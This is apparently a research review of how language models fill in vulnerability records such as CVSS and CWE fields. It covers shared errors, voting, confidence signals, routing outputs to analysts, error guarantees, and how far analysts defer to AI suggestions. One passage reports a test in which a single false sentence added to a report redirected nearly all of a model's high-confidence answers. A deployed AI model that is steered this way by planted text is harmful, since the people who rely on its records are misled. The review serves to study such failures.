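With this form, Opus's score for the email flaw fell from 6.1 to 4.2. It is unclear whether that was an improvement, because the NVD had scored the flaw 3.5 and Huntr had scored it 8.1. For one of the library flaws, the form lowered Opus's score from 9.8 to 7.8, further from both published scores (9.4 and 9.8). Haiku began to treat the file-overwriting flaw too literally, rating only the file that the demonstration had created, and gave it a 4.0.

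The form also increased the number of fields Haiku marked as undetermined across the four reports, from 10 to 26 out of 32. An analyst who had to settle that many fields would save little time.

Small changes in wording also affected the scores. Opus's score for the email flaw was lower, at 2.4, when an earlier version of the form stated that the reporter had not claimed an account takeover. Whoever fills in the form therefore has a lot of influence over the score. A model filled it in for this experiment, but on a real platform that might be done by a reporter who earns more for a severe flaw.

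Ma and colleagues describe an earlier system that also rewrites its input. GPT-3.5 Turbo put each vulnerability description into a more standard form, and a small BERT classifier then predicted the vector. The system's scores on NVD data were off by 0.17 points on average. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

Fine-tuning gave the best accuracy in Feng and colleagues' study. They trained the four small models on about 4,000 other reports, and Qwen reached 56.25%. They also used the 240 test reports to choose the training settings, so the true accuracy is probably lower. A model can learn from training where vendors and reporters usually draw the line between severity levels, but training can't supply facts missing from a report. The model can also learn mistakes in the labels. Huntr's 8.1 score for the email flaw, for example, reflects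 the account takeover that the reporter never claimed.

### Defaulting to common values

Models also tend to predict the most common value. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' test, several models predicted Network too often for Attack Vector, and less common values such as Local too rarely. For User Interaction, they often predicted None when the reference label was Required.

When a description doesn't indicate attack complexity, Low is a sensible guess and will usually be right, because about 84% of the flaws in that test were Low. But every mistake will be a High case labeled Low. If a model answered Low for 1,000 flaws with the same mix, it would report no High cases when there were about 160.

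Random mix-ups would distort the count in the other direction. If a model swapped Low and High 10% of the time, it would label 84 Low cases as High and 16 High cases as Low, so the count of High cases would be 228 instead of 160. Random errors cancel out in the count only if about equal numbers go each way.

Defaulting to common values can also make models overestimate severity, because a Network attack vector, Low complexity and no user interaction all raise the score. This may explain some of the overestimation that Feng and colleagues attribute to how people write reports.

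Overall accuracy can hide how badly a model does on rare categories. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested how well models sort flaws in systems software into the broad families at the top of the CWE hierarchy. On one dataset, StarCoder2, a programming model, classified 61.0% of the flaws correctly. When every family counted equally, whatever its size, the best result on that dataset by any model without further training was 23.8%.

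### Why voting doesn't fix shared mistakes

If models made independent errors, a majority vote would correct many of them. Suppose three models are each wrong 20% of the time. The chance that at least two are wrong on the same flaw would be 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, about half the error rate of a single model. If all three fail on the same flaws, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

Different models' errors partly overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

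*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives a way to express this as a number of independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. If φ is 0, nine models count as nine votes, and if φ is 1, they count as one. The measured correlation was 0.391:

- Effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

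All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On half of these 51 items, the models all wrongly chose the label "contradiction".

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but weaker models that shared a mistake could outvote the models that were right.

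No voting rule can choose the correct answer when every model is wrong, and this limited Jafarikhah and colleagues' combined classifier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that the same limit applies to any method that picks one of the models' answers.

Some shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible reason why different companies' models shared confident errors on a science test. Wrong labels could also explain some shared errors on CVSS fields, because published labels often disagree.

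When models are wrong because a report leaves something out, new information will help more than another vote. Feng and colleagues point out that program analysis can sometimes prove that an application never reaches the vulnerable function in a library it uses. That proof would settle a question the models could only guess at.

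## How are uncertain outputs found, and what does sending them to an analyst gain?

When a report leaves something out, an analyst can read the vendor's advisory or write to the person who found the flaw. Analysts don't have time to do that for every record, so organizations use *routing*, which means accepting some of the model's outputs automatically and sending the rest to an analyst. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes routing as the dominant way of dividing labelling work between models and people.

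An organization needs a *confidence signal* to decide which outputs to send to an analyst. This is any number or label that helps predict whether an output is wrong. Kaur's High, Medium and Low levels are a poor confidence signal because they describe how well a report documents a flaw.

In most published tests, outputs with low confidence are wrong more often, so an analyst who starts with them finds more errors than one who picks cases at random. The advantage varies a lot with the confidence signal, the field and the model. It is likely to be smallest for systematic errors, since a model that applies the wrong definition of Scope can do so with the same confidence every time.

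### Four signals and how they fail

The simplest signal of uncertainty is a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes when asked how sure it is, but these numbers hardly vary. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had two cheap but current models extract attacker groups, CVE identifiers and attack techniques from 315 reports on real intrusions. More than 97% of the stated confidences were 80 or higher, but only 5% to 32% of the answers were right.

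Qian's strict scoring counted a CVE as wrong if a report mentioned it only as background, but useful confidence scores would still have been lower for those CVEs. A more expensive model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was about as overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

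A program can instead use the probabilities that the model assigns as it writes. One measure is the gap between the log probabilities (natural logarithms) of the two likeliest answers:

| Two likeliest answers | Log probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | −0.105 and −2.303 | 2.20 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | −0.598 and −0.799 | 0.20 |

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the probabilities. A gap of 2.20 means the first answer is nine times as likely as the second, and a gap of 0.20 means it is 1.2 times as likely.

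Constrained decoding distorts the gap less than it distorts the probability itself. In the earlier example, removing the forbidden value Medium doubled the probabilities of both High and Low. High was still twice as likely as Low, so the gap between them stayed at 0.69. An analyst who saw only that gap would not know that the model had preferred Medium.

These probabilities also measure how likely the model is to write an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tested them on invoices with 55 fields, where leading models got 26% of the fields wrong. Given one correct and one wrong output, the average log probability was higher for the correct one 70.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The model's stated confidence was higher for the correct one 69.2% of the time. The researchers explain that models cannot detect some causes of error. For example,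 a model that copies garbled text from a bad scan may give every character a high probability.

Many companies don't provide token probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, got no usable ones from any of the 19 language models they reached through online services.

Agreement between repeated runs can be used to find uncertain outputs from any model. A program asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how often the answers match. Qian used five runs. Depending on the model and the type of information, the 30% of answers with the highest agreement were 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate than the whole set. The model's stated confidence improved accuracy by ten points or more in only two of the six combinations of model and information type.

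Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared six signals on eight datasets and found that agreement between runs best separated correct outputs from incorrect ones on seven of them. The exception was the task most like schema completion, in which models filled in labelled fields. On that task, a signal based on token probabilities scored 0.82 and agreement scored 0.73, where random guessing would score 0.5. An organization with access to token probabilities should therefore test both signals.

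Repeated runs take more compute, and they don't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, because its answers still agree. Asking different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and Kim and colleagues found that they often don't. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a video-labelling system that uses only one model because a second or third often repeated the first one's label.

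The fourth signal comes from a separate checker. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a second model estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people review a sample weighted towards the most likely errors, up to a fixed budget. However, the same input may mislead both models.

Qian tested this by adding one false sentence to a report, attributing something to the wrong attacker or incident. In 45 test cases, the sentence reversed between 95.6% and 100% of the high-confidence answers. A sentence about a fake vulnerability, explicitly marked as unrelated, still led to a false link in up to 26.7% of cases. Neither having the model check its own work nor using a separate checker solved the problem. The fabricated SQLite advisories would probably have passed all four kinds of check, since none of them tests whether the report itself is true.

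### Ranking and calibration

A confidence signal can be good in two ways. It can *rank* outputs well, which means that wrong outputs tend to get lower numbers than right ones. It can also be *calibrated*, which means that the numbers match how often the outputs are correct. For example, 80% of the outputs that a calibrated model marks as 80% certain are correct.

Confidence scores can rank right answers above wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as when a model assigns 95% to every right answer and 94% to every wrong one. If a model is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% to every answer, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to review.

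Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping outputs with similar confidence and taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average these differences, weighting each by the number of outputs in its group. Suppose a model is 95% confident about 60 outputs and gets 90% right, and is 70% confident about another 40 and gets half right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.11. Qian measured calibration errors on CVE identifiers of 0.84 to 0.94 for stated confidence and 0.16 to 0.21 for agreement between runs.

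Some language models state their confidence more accurately than that. Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 language models on 18 social science tasks, such as recognizing sarcasm or political stance, along with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted option instead of writing text. Jev's median calibration error was 0.157, lower than the error in the confidence stated by 16 of the language models. The other three, all Claude models, had lower errors than Jev, and the lowest was 0.066.

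Training can also make errors easier to find. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that reported high confidence in nearly all its errors. After the researchers trained it to give calibrated confidence, it reported low confidence in most of its remaining errors, so an analyst reviewing uncertain outputs would see them.

Good calibration on one task doesn't carry over to another. When Jev was at least 90% confident, it was right 81.5% of the time on the median task, below the 85% that Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted. On a task about recognizing empathy, it was right 38.3% of the time at that confidence level, hardly better than the 37.1% from always giving the same answer. An organization that trusts a model's confidence on Attack Vector therefore has to test it separately on Technical Impact. Ullah and colleagues recommend that studies of vulnerability prioritization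 report calibration as well as accuracy.

### A simulation with Python code

Kaur's source on the analysts' role is a simulation of routing by Farr, Talty and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems*. They showed GPT-4o 1,096 Python functions, about 10% of them vulnerable, and asked whether each one was. The gap between the log probabilities of the two likeliest answers decided what happened next:

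- large gap, "vulnerable": quarantine the code
- large gap, "not vulnerable": clear the code for use
- small gap: send the code to an analyst

The researchers compared review by confidence with sending the same number of functions to the analyst at random. They used three prompts: one with no examples, one with ten examples covering various weaknesses ("cross-domain"), and one with two examples of the exact weakness in question ("in-domain"). The in-domain prompt limited the test to seven weaknesses and 606 functions. Each cell gives the F1 score for random review, then for review by confidence.

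| Share reviewed | No examples | Cross-domain examples | In-domain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.151 | 0.183 | 0.206 |
| 10% | 0.193 / 0.193 | 0.273 / 0.291 | 0.292 / 0.364 |
| 25% | 0.244 / 0.266 | 0.372 / 0.457 | 0.484 / 0.550 |
| 50% | 0.400 / 0.399 | 0.588 / 0.771 | 0.581 / 0.761 |
| 75% | 0.640 / 0.601 | 0.815 / 0.935 | 0.851 / 0.926 |

When the model was given cross-domain examples and half the functions were reviewed, routing by confidence scored 0.771, compared with 0.588 for random review. Without examples, routing by confidence scored almost no better than random review, and it scored slightly worse when 75% of the functions were reviewed. Farr and colleagues conclude that no routing strategy can make up for a model that doesn't understand the task.

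Most of the improvement in the table comes from the analyst. Reviewing a random half of the outputs raised the cross-domain score by 0.405, and choosing the half by confidence instead added another 0.183. Farr and colleagues call their results an upper limit because they assumed the analyst was always right.

GPT-4o contributed little on its own. If 10% of the functions are vulnerable, a program that labels every function vulnerable has a precision of 0.10, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18. The researchers describe their scores as averages over both classes, and a program that labels every function safe would score about 0.47 on that measure.

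The gaps were also much larger than the model's accuracy justified. They were commonly between 10 and 20, and at a gap of 10 the model assigns the first answer about 22,000 times the probability of the second. Yet errors remained in the more certain half of the outputs even after a perfect analyst had checked the less certain half. The gap was useful for ranking outputs, but not for estimating the probability that an answer was right.

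It is hard to say how far the result applies to vulnerability records. The task was to answer a yes-or-no question about code, whereas filling in a schema means reading a report and choosing from up to four values per field, or from hundreds for weakness categories. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-4o.

### Letting models vote

Several projects use disagreement between models to decide what people should check. In *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 classified code snippets in 277 programming languages. A person reviewed a snippet if all three models disagreed, or if two agreed with a confidence below 0.8.

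| Task | Reviewed | Accuracy of accepted outputs | Accuracy of reviewed outputs | Best single model overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript or not | 0% | 99.1% | – | 98.6% |
| Web development or not | 6.7% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| One of five fixed categories | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Models may name the category | 67.2% | 83.6% | 96.0% | 45.2% |

The workload doubled when the models could name their own categories, partly because the models used different names for the same thing, such as "hardware description" and "HDL programming". The last task also contained only snippets that didn't fit the five categories, so it was harder to begin with. Yuan and colleagues give its overall accuracy as 85.5%, but the two parts in the table average 91.9%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

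With five fixed categories, the system accepted two thirds of the outputs without review, and 8.5% of those were still wrong. The third that analysts reviewed had no remaining errors.

CyberSecAI's *CISA Vulnrichment* describes a project that used agreement between models to check existing labels. The author asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether they agreed with about 1,800 weakness categories that CISA had assigned. Running GPT-4o on the full set cost about $2. The author then reviewed the labels that all three models rejected and concluded that more than 75% of them were wrong. CISA accepted the first three corrections within about a day.

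One recurring error involved the word "leak". Some descriptions of memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory, had the label CWE-200, which means exposure of sensitive information. The three models could catch this error because they were checking labels they had not assigned and did not make the same mistake.

The project shows that a unanimous objection is worth an analyst's time. It doesn't show how many wrong labels the models missed, because the author did not check the labels that the models accepted or that only two of them rejected. The 75% figure also depends on one person's judgment.

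A much larger test of voting gave less encouraging results. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three open models sort 6,639 AI incidents into 20 risk categories. They used whether all three models agreed, two agreed or none did as a confidence signal.

The vote's reliability depended heavily on the category. Of the incidents it classified as prompt injection, 93% belonged there. For weaknesses in vector databases, which store text as numbers, the figure was 13%, because the models confused them with data poisoning and similar problems. One reviewer examined 1,200 incidents from all three levels of agreement and overrode the vote on 553. Lambros and Wilson report these percentages by category but not by level of agreement, so it is unclear how much more reliable the unanimous votes were.

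The description of the vote also contradicts itself. According to one passage, the models could mark an incident as outside the taxonomy, and 2,394 incidents received that label. According to another, the classifier never used that option, although about 38% of the reviewed incidents belonged outside the taxonomy. If the second account is right, then whenever the models agreed unanimously on one of those incidents, they agreed on a wrong answer.

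### Errors that look certain

Analysts who review only outputs below a confidence threshold can catch only the errors that fall below it. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, measured how many errors lie above a high threshold. They trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, some on 3,800 human labels and others on nearly 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 or the open model Qwen3.5.

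| Source of the training labels | Share of errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| People | 2% to 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% to 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21% to 39% |

If an organization accepted everything above 90%, up to 39% of the errors would never reach its reviewers. In most comparisons, the classifiers that learned from GPT-5.2 were more accurate overall than those that learned from people, but they could still be harder to supervise.

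The figures describe the confidence of the small classifiers, not of GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5. They matter for vulnerability records because small classifiers do well on CVSS fields, and a team with few past records might train one on a large model's output. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference in confidence, because the classifiers in the lower two rows also had more than six times as many training examples, which may itself have made them more confident.

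### Where to set the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *E* the cost of accepting a wrong output, and *R* the cost of a review. Accepting an output costs *p* × *E* on average. Reviewing it costs *R*, if the analyst always finds the right answer. So a review is worthwhile when:

- *p* × *E* > *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / *E*

If a review costs $5 and a wrong value costs $50, an analyst should check every output with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces such rules to C. K. Chow and adds the chance that the reviewer is wrong. If analysts err in 4% of reviews, their errors add an expected $2 (0.04 × $50) to the cost of each review, which raises the threshold from 10% to 14%.

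To see how the threshold affects workload, take 1,000 invented outputs from a calibrated model, 130 of them wrong.

| Confidence | Outputs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Over 95% | 400 | 12 (3%) |
| 90% to 95% | 200 | 14 (7%) |
| 80% to 90% | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| 60% to 80% | 120 | 36 (30%) |
| Under 60% | 80 | 38 (48%) |

With the same costs and an analyst who is always right, the results would be:

| Accept if confidence is above | Reviews | Errors left | Overall accuracy | Total cost |
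|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (accept everything) | 0 | 130 | 87.0% | $6,500 |
| 60% | 80 | 92 | 90.8% | $5,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 56 | 94.4% | $3,800 |
| 90% | 400 | 26 | 97.4% | $3,300 |
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 98.8% | $3,600 |
| 100% (review everything) | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | $5,000 |

Analysts find 38 errors in the first 80 reviews, but raising the threshold from 90% to 95% adds 200 reviews and finds only 14 more. The 90% threshold costs the least, as the rule predicts. Analysts would find about 52 errors by reviewing 400 outputs at random, compared with 104 by reviewing the 400 most uncertain ones.

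The rule needs a calibrated signal, because *p* is a probability. If outputs with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the rule will accept outputs that an analyst should see. An organization can correct this by having analysts label a sample of outputs and replacing each confidence level with the accuracy they find at that level.

The harm from an error also varies from record to record, so a single confidence threshold does not suit every case. Under CISA's directive, Technical Impact does not affect the outcome for three of the eight combinations of the other answers, so checking it in those cases gains nothing for that purpose, however low the model's confidence. In the other five, wrongly answering "partial" can delay an urgent fix, while wrongly answering "total" wastes some work. An agency might therefore reasonably accept "total" at 80% confidence but require 95% for "partial".

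The share of values flagged in each field also understates the analyst's work, because reading a report to check one field is already much of the work of checking every field. If a program flags 10% of the values in each of the eight CVSS fields, and the flags are independent, 57% of the records (1 − 0.9⁸) have at least one flag. Flags probably cluster in vague reports, which would lower that share.

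A system can try a second automated step on some doubtful outputs before sending them to a person. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, a system that kept Jev's confident answers and passed the rest to a language model matched the language model alone at a quarter to half the cost. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for rule-based labelling in online retail. The router estimates when a quick answer is enough, when the model should reason at length, and when neither is reliable and a person should decide.

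### Guaranteeing an error rate

An organization may care less about the average cost than about a promise, such as "no more than 10% of the accepted values are wrong". Methods for keeping such promises go by names like conformal risk control. A typical one works like this:

1. Analysts label a random sample of records, the calibration set, and the model fills in the same records.
2. Starting with the strictest threshold, a program counts the errors among the outputs that it would accept.
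3. It adds a safety margin, since the sample may have been lucky.
4. It loosens the threshold step by step until the error rate plus the margin exceeds the target, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

The simplest margin that Kotte considers is √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of accepted outputs in the sample and δ is the permitted chance that the promise fails. With δ at 10% and 200 accepted outputs, the margin is 8.7 percentage points. The program could then promise an error rate of at most 10% only if the sample contained no more than two errors. With 1,000 accepted outputs, the margin shrinks to 3.9 points and the sample could contain up to 61 errors.

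More elaborate formulas need less data. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, signal and target. The simple formula found an acceptable threshold for 51 of them, while the best alternative found one for 80. In the main test, none of these thresholds violated its guarantee. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proposes a lighter method whose guarantee relies on large-sample approximations.

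No formula can avoid a certain minimum of reviews. Let μ be the model's error rate and α the target. In the best possible case, the signal is perfect and every reviewed output is a wrong one. If analysts review a share *r* of the outputs, then μ − *r* wrong outputs remain among the 1 − *r* that the program accepts. Keeping that ratio at or below α requires:

- *r* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

The model that Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned chose the wrong weakness category for 29.1% of flaws and got 51.2% of complete CVSS vectors wrong. To cut the error rate among outputs accepted without review to 10%, analysts would have to review at least 21% of the categories and at least 46% of the vectors. They would have to review more in practice, because these minimums assume that only wrong outputs are flagged, and a real uncertainty signal also flags correct ones.

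An error guarantee can cover all outputs or only the accepted ones, and the difference matters. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees the error rate over the whole set, including the items that people label, which it counts as correct. If people label half of the items, a 5% overall guarantee allows up to 10% of the accepted outputs to be wrong.

HyPAC uses two thresholds to divide work among a quick model, a slower reasoning model and a person. On a set of mathematics problems with a target error rate of 5%, its average error was 4.0%, and it cost 78.5% less than having people answer everything. This saving is hard to translate into wages because HyPAC prices a human answer as 32,768 tokens of model output. In its experiments, a signal based on token probabilities gave steadier results than stated confidence.

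All these guarantees depend on later records resembling the calibration set. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. New vulnerability records have been arriving much faster this autumn, so thresholds from the spring may no longer be valid. Changing the model or rewording the prompt also requires a new calibration set.

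A second assumption is that the analysts' labels are right. Zeng and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, as does the retail system, though its designers acknowledge that reviewers can disagree. The guarantee is therefore only that the model will seldom differ from the analysts who labelled the calibration set. If they misread Scope, a model that repeats their mistake still meets the guarantee.

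The guarantee also holds only on average. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a single threshold set to keep the overall error rate below 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, at least one group's error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. Weakness categories would be prone to this because models are almost perfect on cross-site scripting and nearly always wrong on rare categories. Setting a separate threshold for each group solves the problem in principle, but rare categories seldom have enough labelled examples to set one.

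Kotte also tested a monitor that keeps checking after deployment and stops accepting outputs when it can no longer show that the error rate is below the target. It worked as intended in all 16 cases with changed data. However, it needed the correct answer for every output, including the accepted ones, and in ordinary routing analysts supply answers only for the outputs they review. Analysts could detect that a threshold has stopped working with less effort by checking a random sample of accepted outputs.

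## Do analysts correct the model or defer to it?

Farr and colleagues' simulation and most of the routing calculations are based on the assumption that analysts are always right. Real analysts disagree with each other even without a model. They also tend to move towards a model's answer when they can see it, so a review can leave an error in place and make it look confirmed.

### How far people agree without a model

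For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users each score four flaws under version 3.1. The study concentrated on three of the fields that experienced scorers had said cause arguments. The official values below follow FIRST's worked examples.

| Field | Flaw | Official value | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Malicious download in Chrome | Network | about 70% |
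| Attack Vector | Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | Local | about 60% |
| Attack Vector | Interception of network traffic | Network | about 60% |
| User Interaction | Cross-site scripting through a link the victim clicks | Required | 76% |
| User Interaction | Cross-site scripting stored on a page the victim visits | Required | 58% |
| Scope | Both cross-site scripting flaws | Changed | about 40% |
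| Scope | Chrome, Acrobat and an SQL injection | Unchanged | about 60% |

For each of the five flaws, about 60% of participants chose Unchanged for Scope, whether or not that was the official value, so their answers hardly depended on the flaw. With a 60–40 split, two participants picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% for two coin tosses. One participant also compared opinions to coin tosses: "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

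Participants also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of their original flaws again, mixed with two new ones. Of these 59, 68% changed the severity rating of at least one original flaw. In total, 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) differed from the first.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people chose the official values. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read it. 57% said Availability covers access to data, although the official definition covers only the operation of the service. Models also do badly on Availability, and one reason may be that the people who wrote the reference labels misunderstood the field too.

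These figures exaggerate ordinary disagreement, because the researchers chose the fields and flaws that cause trouble. Wunder and colleagues also describe a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 people scored flaws, most of them chosen at random, under CVSS version 2. Their severity levels differed from the NVD's in 38% of cases. Dixit and colleagues' fine-tuned model differed from its reference labels in 30% of cases, though it used a newer version of CVSS and had trained on thousands of past scores.

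### What a suggestion does to people's answers

A suggestion can easily sway people who are unsure between two values. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a preregistered experiment, filing their hypotheses before they collected the data. They had 410 crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) read quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston and mark the themes each quote mentioned, such as mistrust of vaccines. The workers made more than 7,000 annotations.

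Five people labelled each quote. A control group worked alone, and the other groups saw a model's suggestions in one of three formats:

- a list of suggested tags below the quote
- the same list, with a note that it came from AI
- suggested answers already highlighted on the form

GPT-4's suggestions did not save workers time, although the researchers had expected them to. Workers on the New York quotes took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them. Part of the extra time may have been spent answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers.

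Workers who saw GPT-4's suggested tags gave answers much closer to the model's. A majority of the five workers chose 81% to 87% of the suggested tags, depending on the format, compared with 40% in the control group. Disclosing that the tags came from AI made little difference. Highlighting increased unanimity the most, with all five workers agreeing on 38% of the suggested tags, compared with 8% in the control group.

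This affects any test that uses reviewed labels as the reference. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the control group's labels, but the same output got 0.79 when scored against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. For one theme, health education and support, its F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A company that measured its model against records that analysts had already reviewed could overestimate the model's accuracy in the same way.

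The suggestions also changed which motives appeared common. Workers in the control group found only four quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, making this the rarest personal motive. Workers who received suggestions found 19, which tied it for second most common.

It is unclear whether the labels became worse, because the experiment had no answer key apart from the control group's majority, and the suggestions may have reminded workers of themes they had overlooked. Workers also failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without them, so they had not stopped reading altogether.

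### Do security professionals defer too?

Crowd workers have little reason to dispute a suggestion about an unfamiliar community's opinions, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist more. But the crowd workers' task is more like vulnerability scoring than it seems, since professionals' answers on Scope are nearly random.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the best evidence on professionals, a randomized trial at Microsoft that recruited 167 security analysts to decide whether reported emails were malicious. One group of 56 saw the verdict and explanation of Microsoft's AI agent, and a control group of 52 saw neither. A third group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had ordered them.

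The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict. Bono supported each false "not malicious" verdict with a plausible explanation adapted from the agent's verdicts on harmless emails. The table gives the share of analysts' answers that matched the agent's verdict.

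| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly labeled an attack benign, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono reports that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and the difference from the control group on those was not statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the trial could have failed to detect a fairly large effect.

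The analysts had some reason to treat the two verdicts differently, because Bono had told them that "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time. Following the agent also improved their overall accuracy. Of the 20 emails per queue that the agent called "not malicious", analysts who saw the verdicts classified about 16.9 correctly, compared with about 13.2 for the control group. Accepting all 20 verdicts without review would have been right 19 times. Bono concludes that people should not review these emails at all, which makes sense if the agent's misses are rare and do little harm.

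In the invented routing example, a 90% threshold sent 104 errors to an analyst and accepted 26. If analysts missed 17% of the errors they reviewed, as the control group did with the planted attacks, about 44 errors would remain, including the 26 already accepted. If they missed 46%, about 74 would remain. The rates could be very different for vulnerability records, and analysts may be more suspicious of a value that a program has flagged as uncertain.

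The trial was also a vendor's test of its own product. Two papers from 2026 study security analysts in other settings, but neither can measure deference the same way.

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible intrusions. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report. Other analysts could use it during the last four months. They reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

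The researchers attribute the high rate of reuse to how easily analysts could check the output, which presented evidence in the usual format and included screenshots of the lookups. But they had no control group and did not plant errors, so the rate doesn't show whether analysts checked the output. If the assistant was good, analysts would have reused most of its output even without checking it.

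Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts. Their accuracy was 65% with only a confidence bar, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional written reason. Participants read the written reasons quickly, and novices tended to trust them too much. Everyone saw recommendations, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

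No published study seems to have measured how analysts treat a model's suggested values for CVSS, CWE or SSVC fields. Judging from the phishing trial, professionals probably defer to the model to some extent, and defer most when they believe it is usually right.

### When the model catches what people missed

When the model is right, analysts who move towards its answer improve their own, as with the first weakness labels that CISA corrected. Two studies outside security report similar results.

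*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) studied labels for short sentences in the language-learning app Duolingo. The labels record what a sentence implies about its speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Experts relabelled a selection of sentences under more detailed guidelines. Against these new labels, the original ones had precision above 0.9 on eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often around 0.5, meaning that people had often missed labels that applied. A model caught some of these omissions, including one for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

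The recall figure probably makes the original annotators look worse than they were. The researchers chose many of the sentences because a model disagreed with the original labels. They had also changed the guidelines after the original annotation, so some labels counted as misses may have been correct under the old ones. The models also made mistakes, such as labelling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mother.

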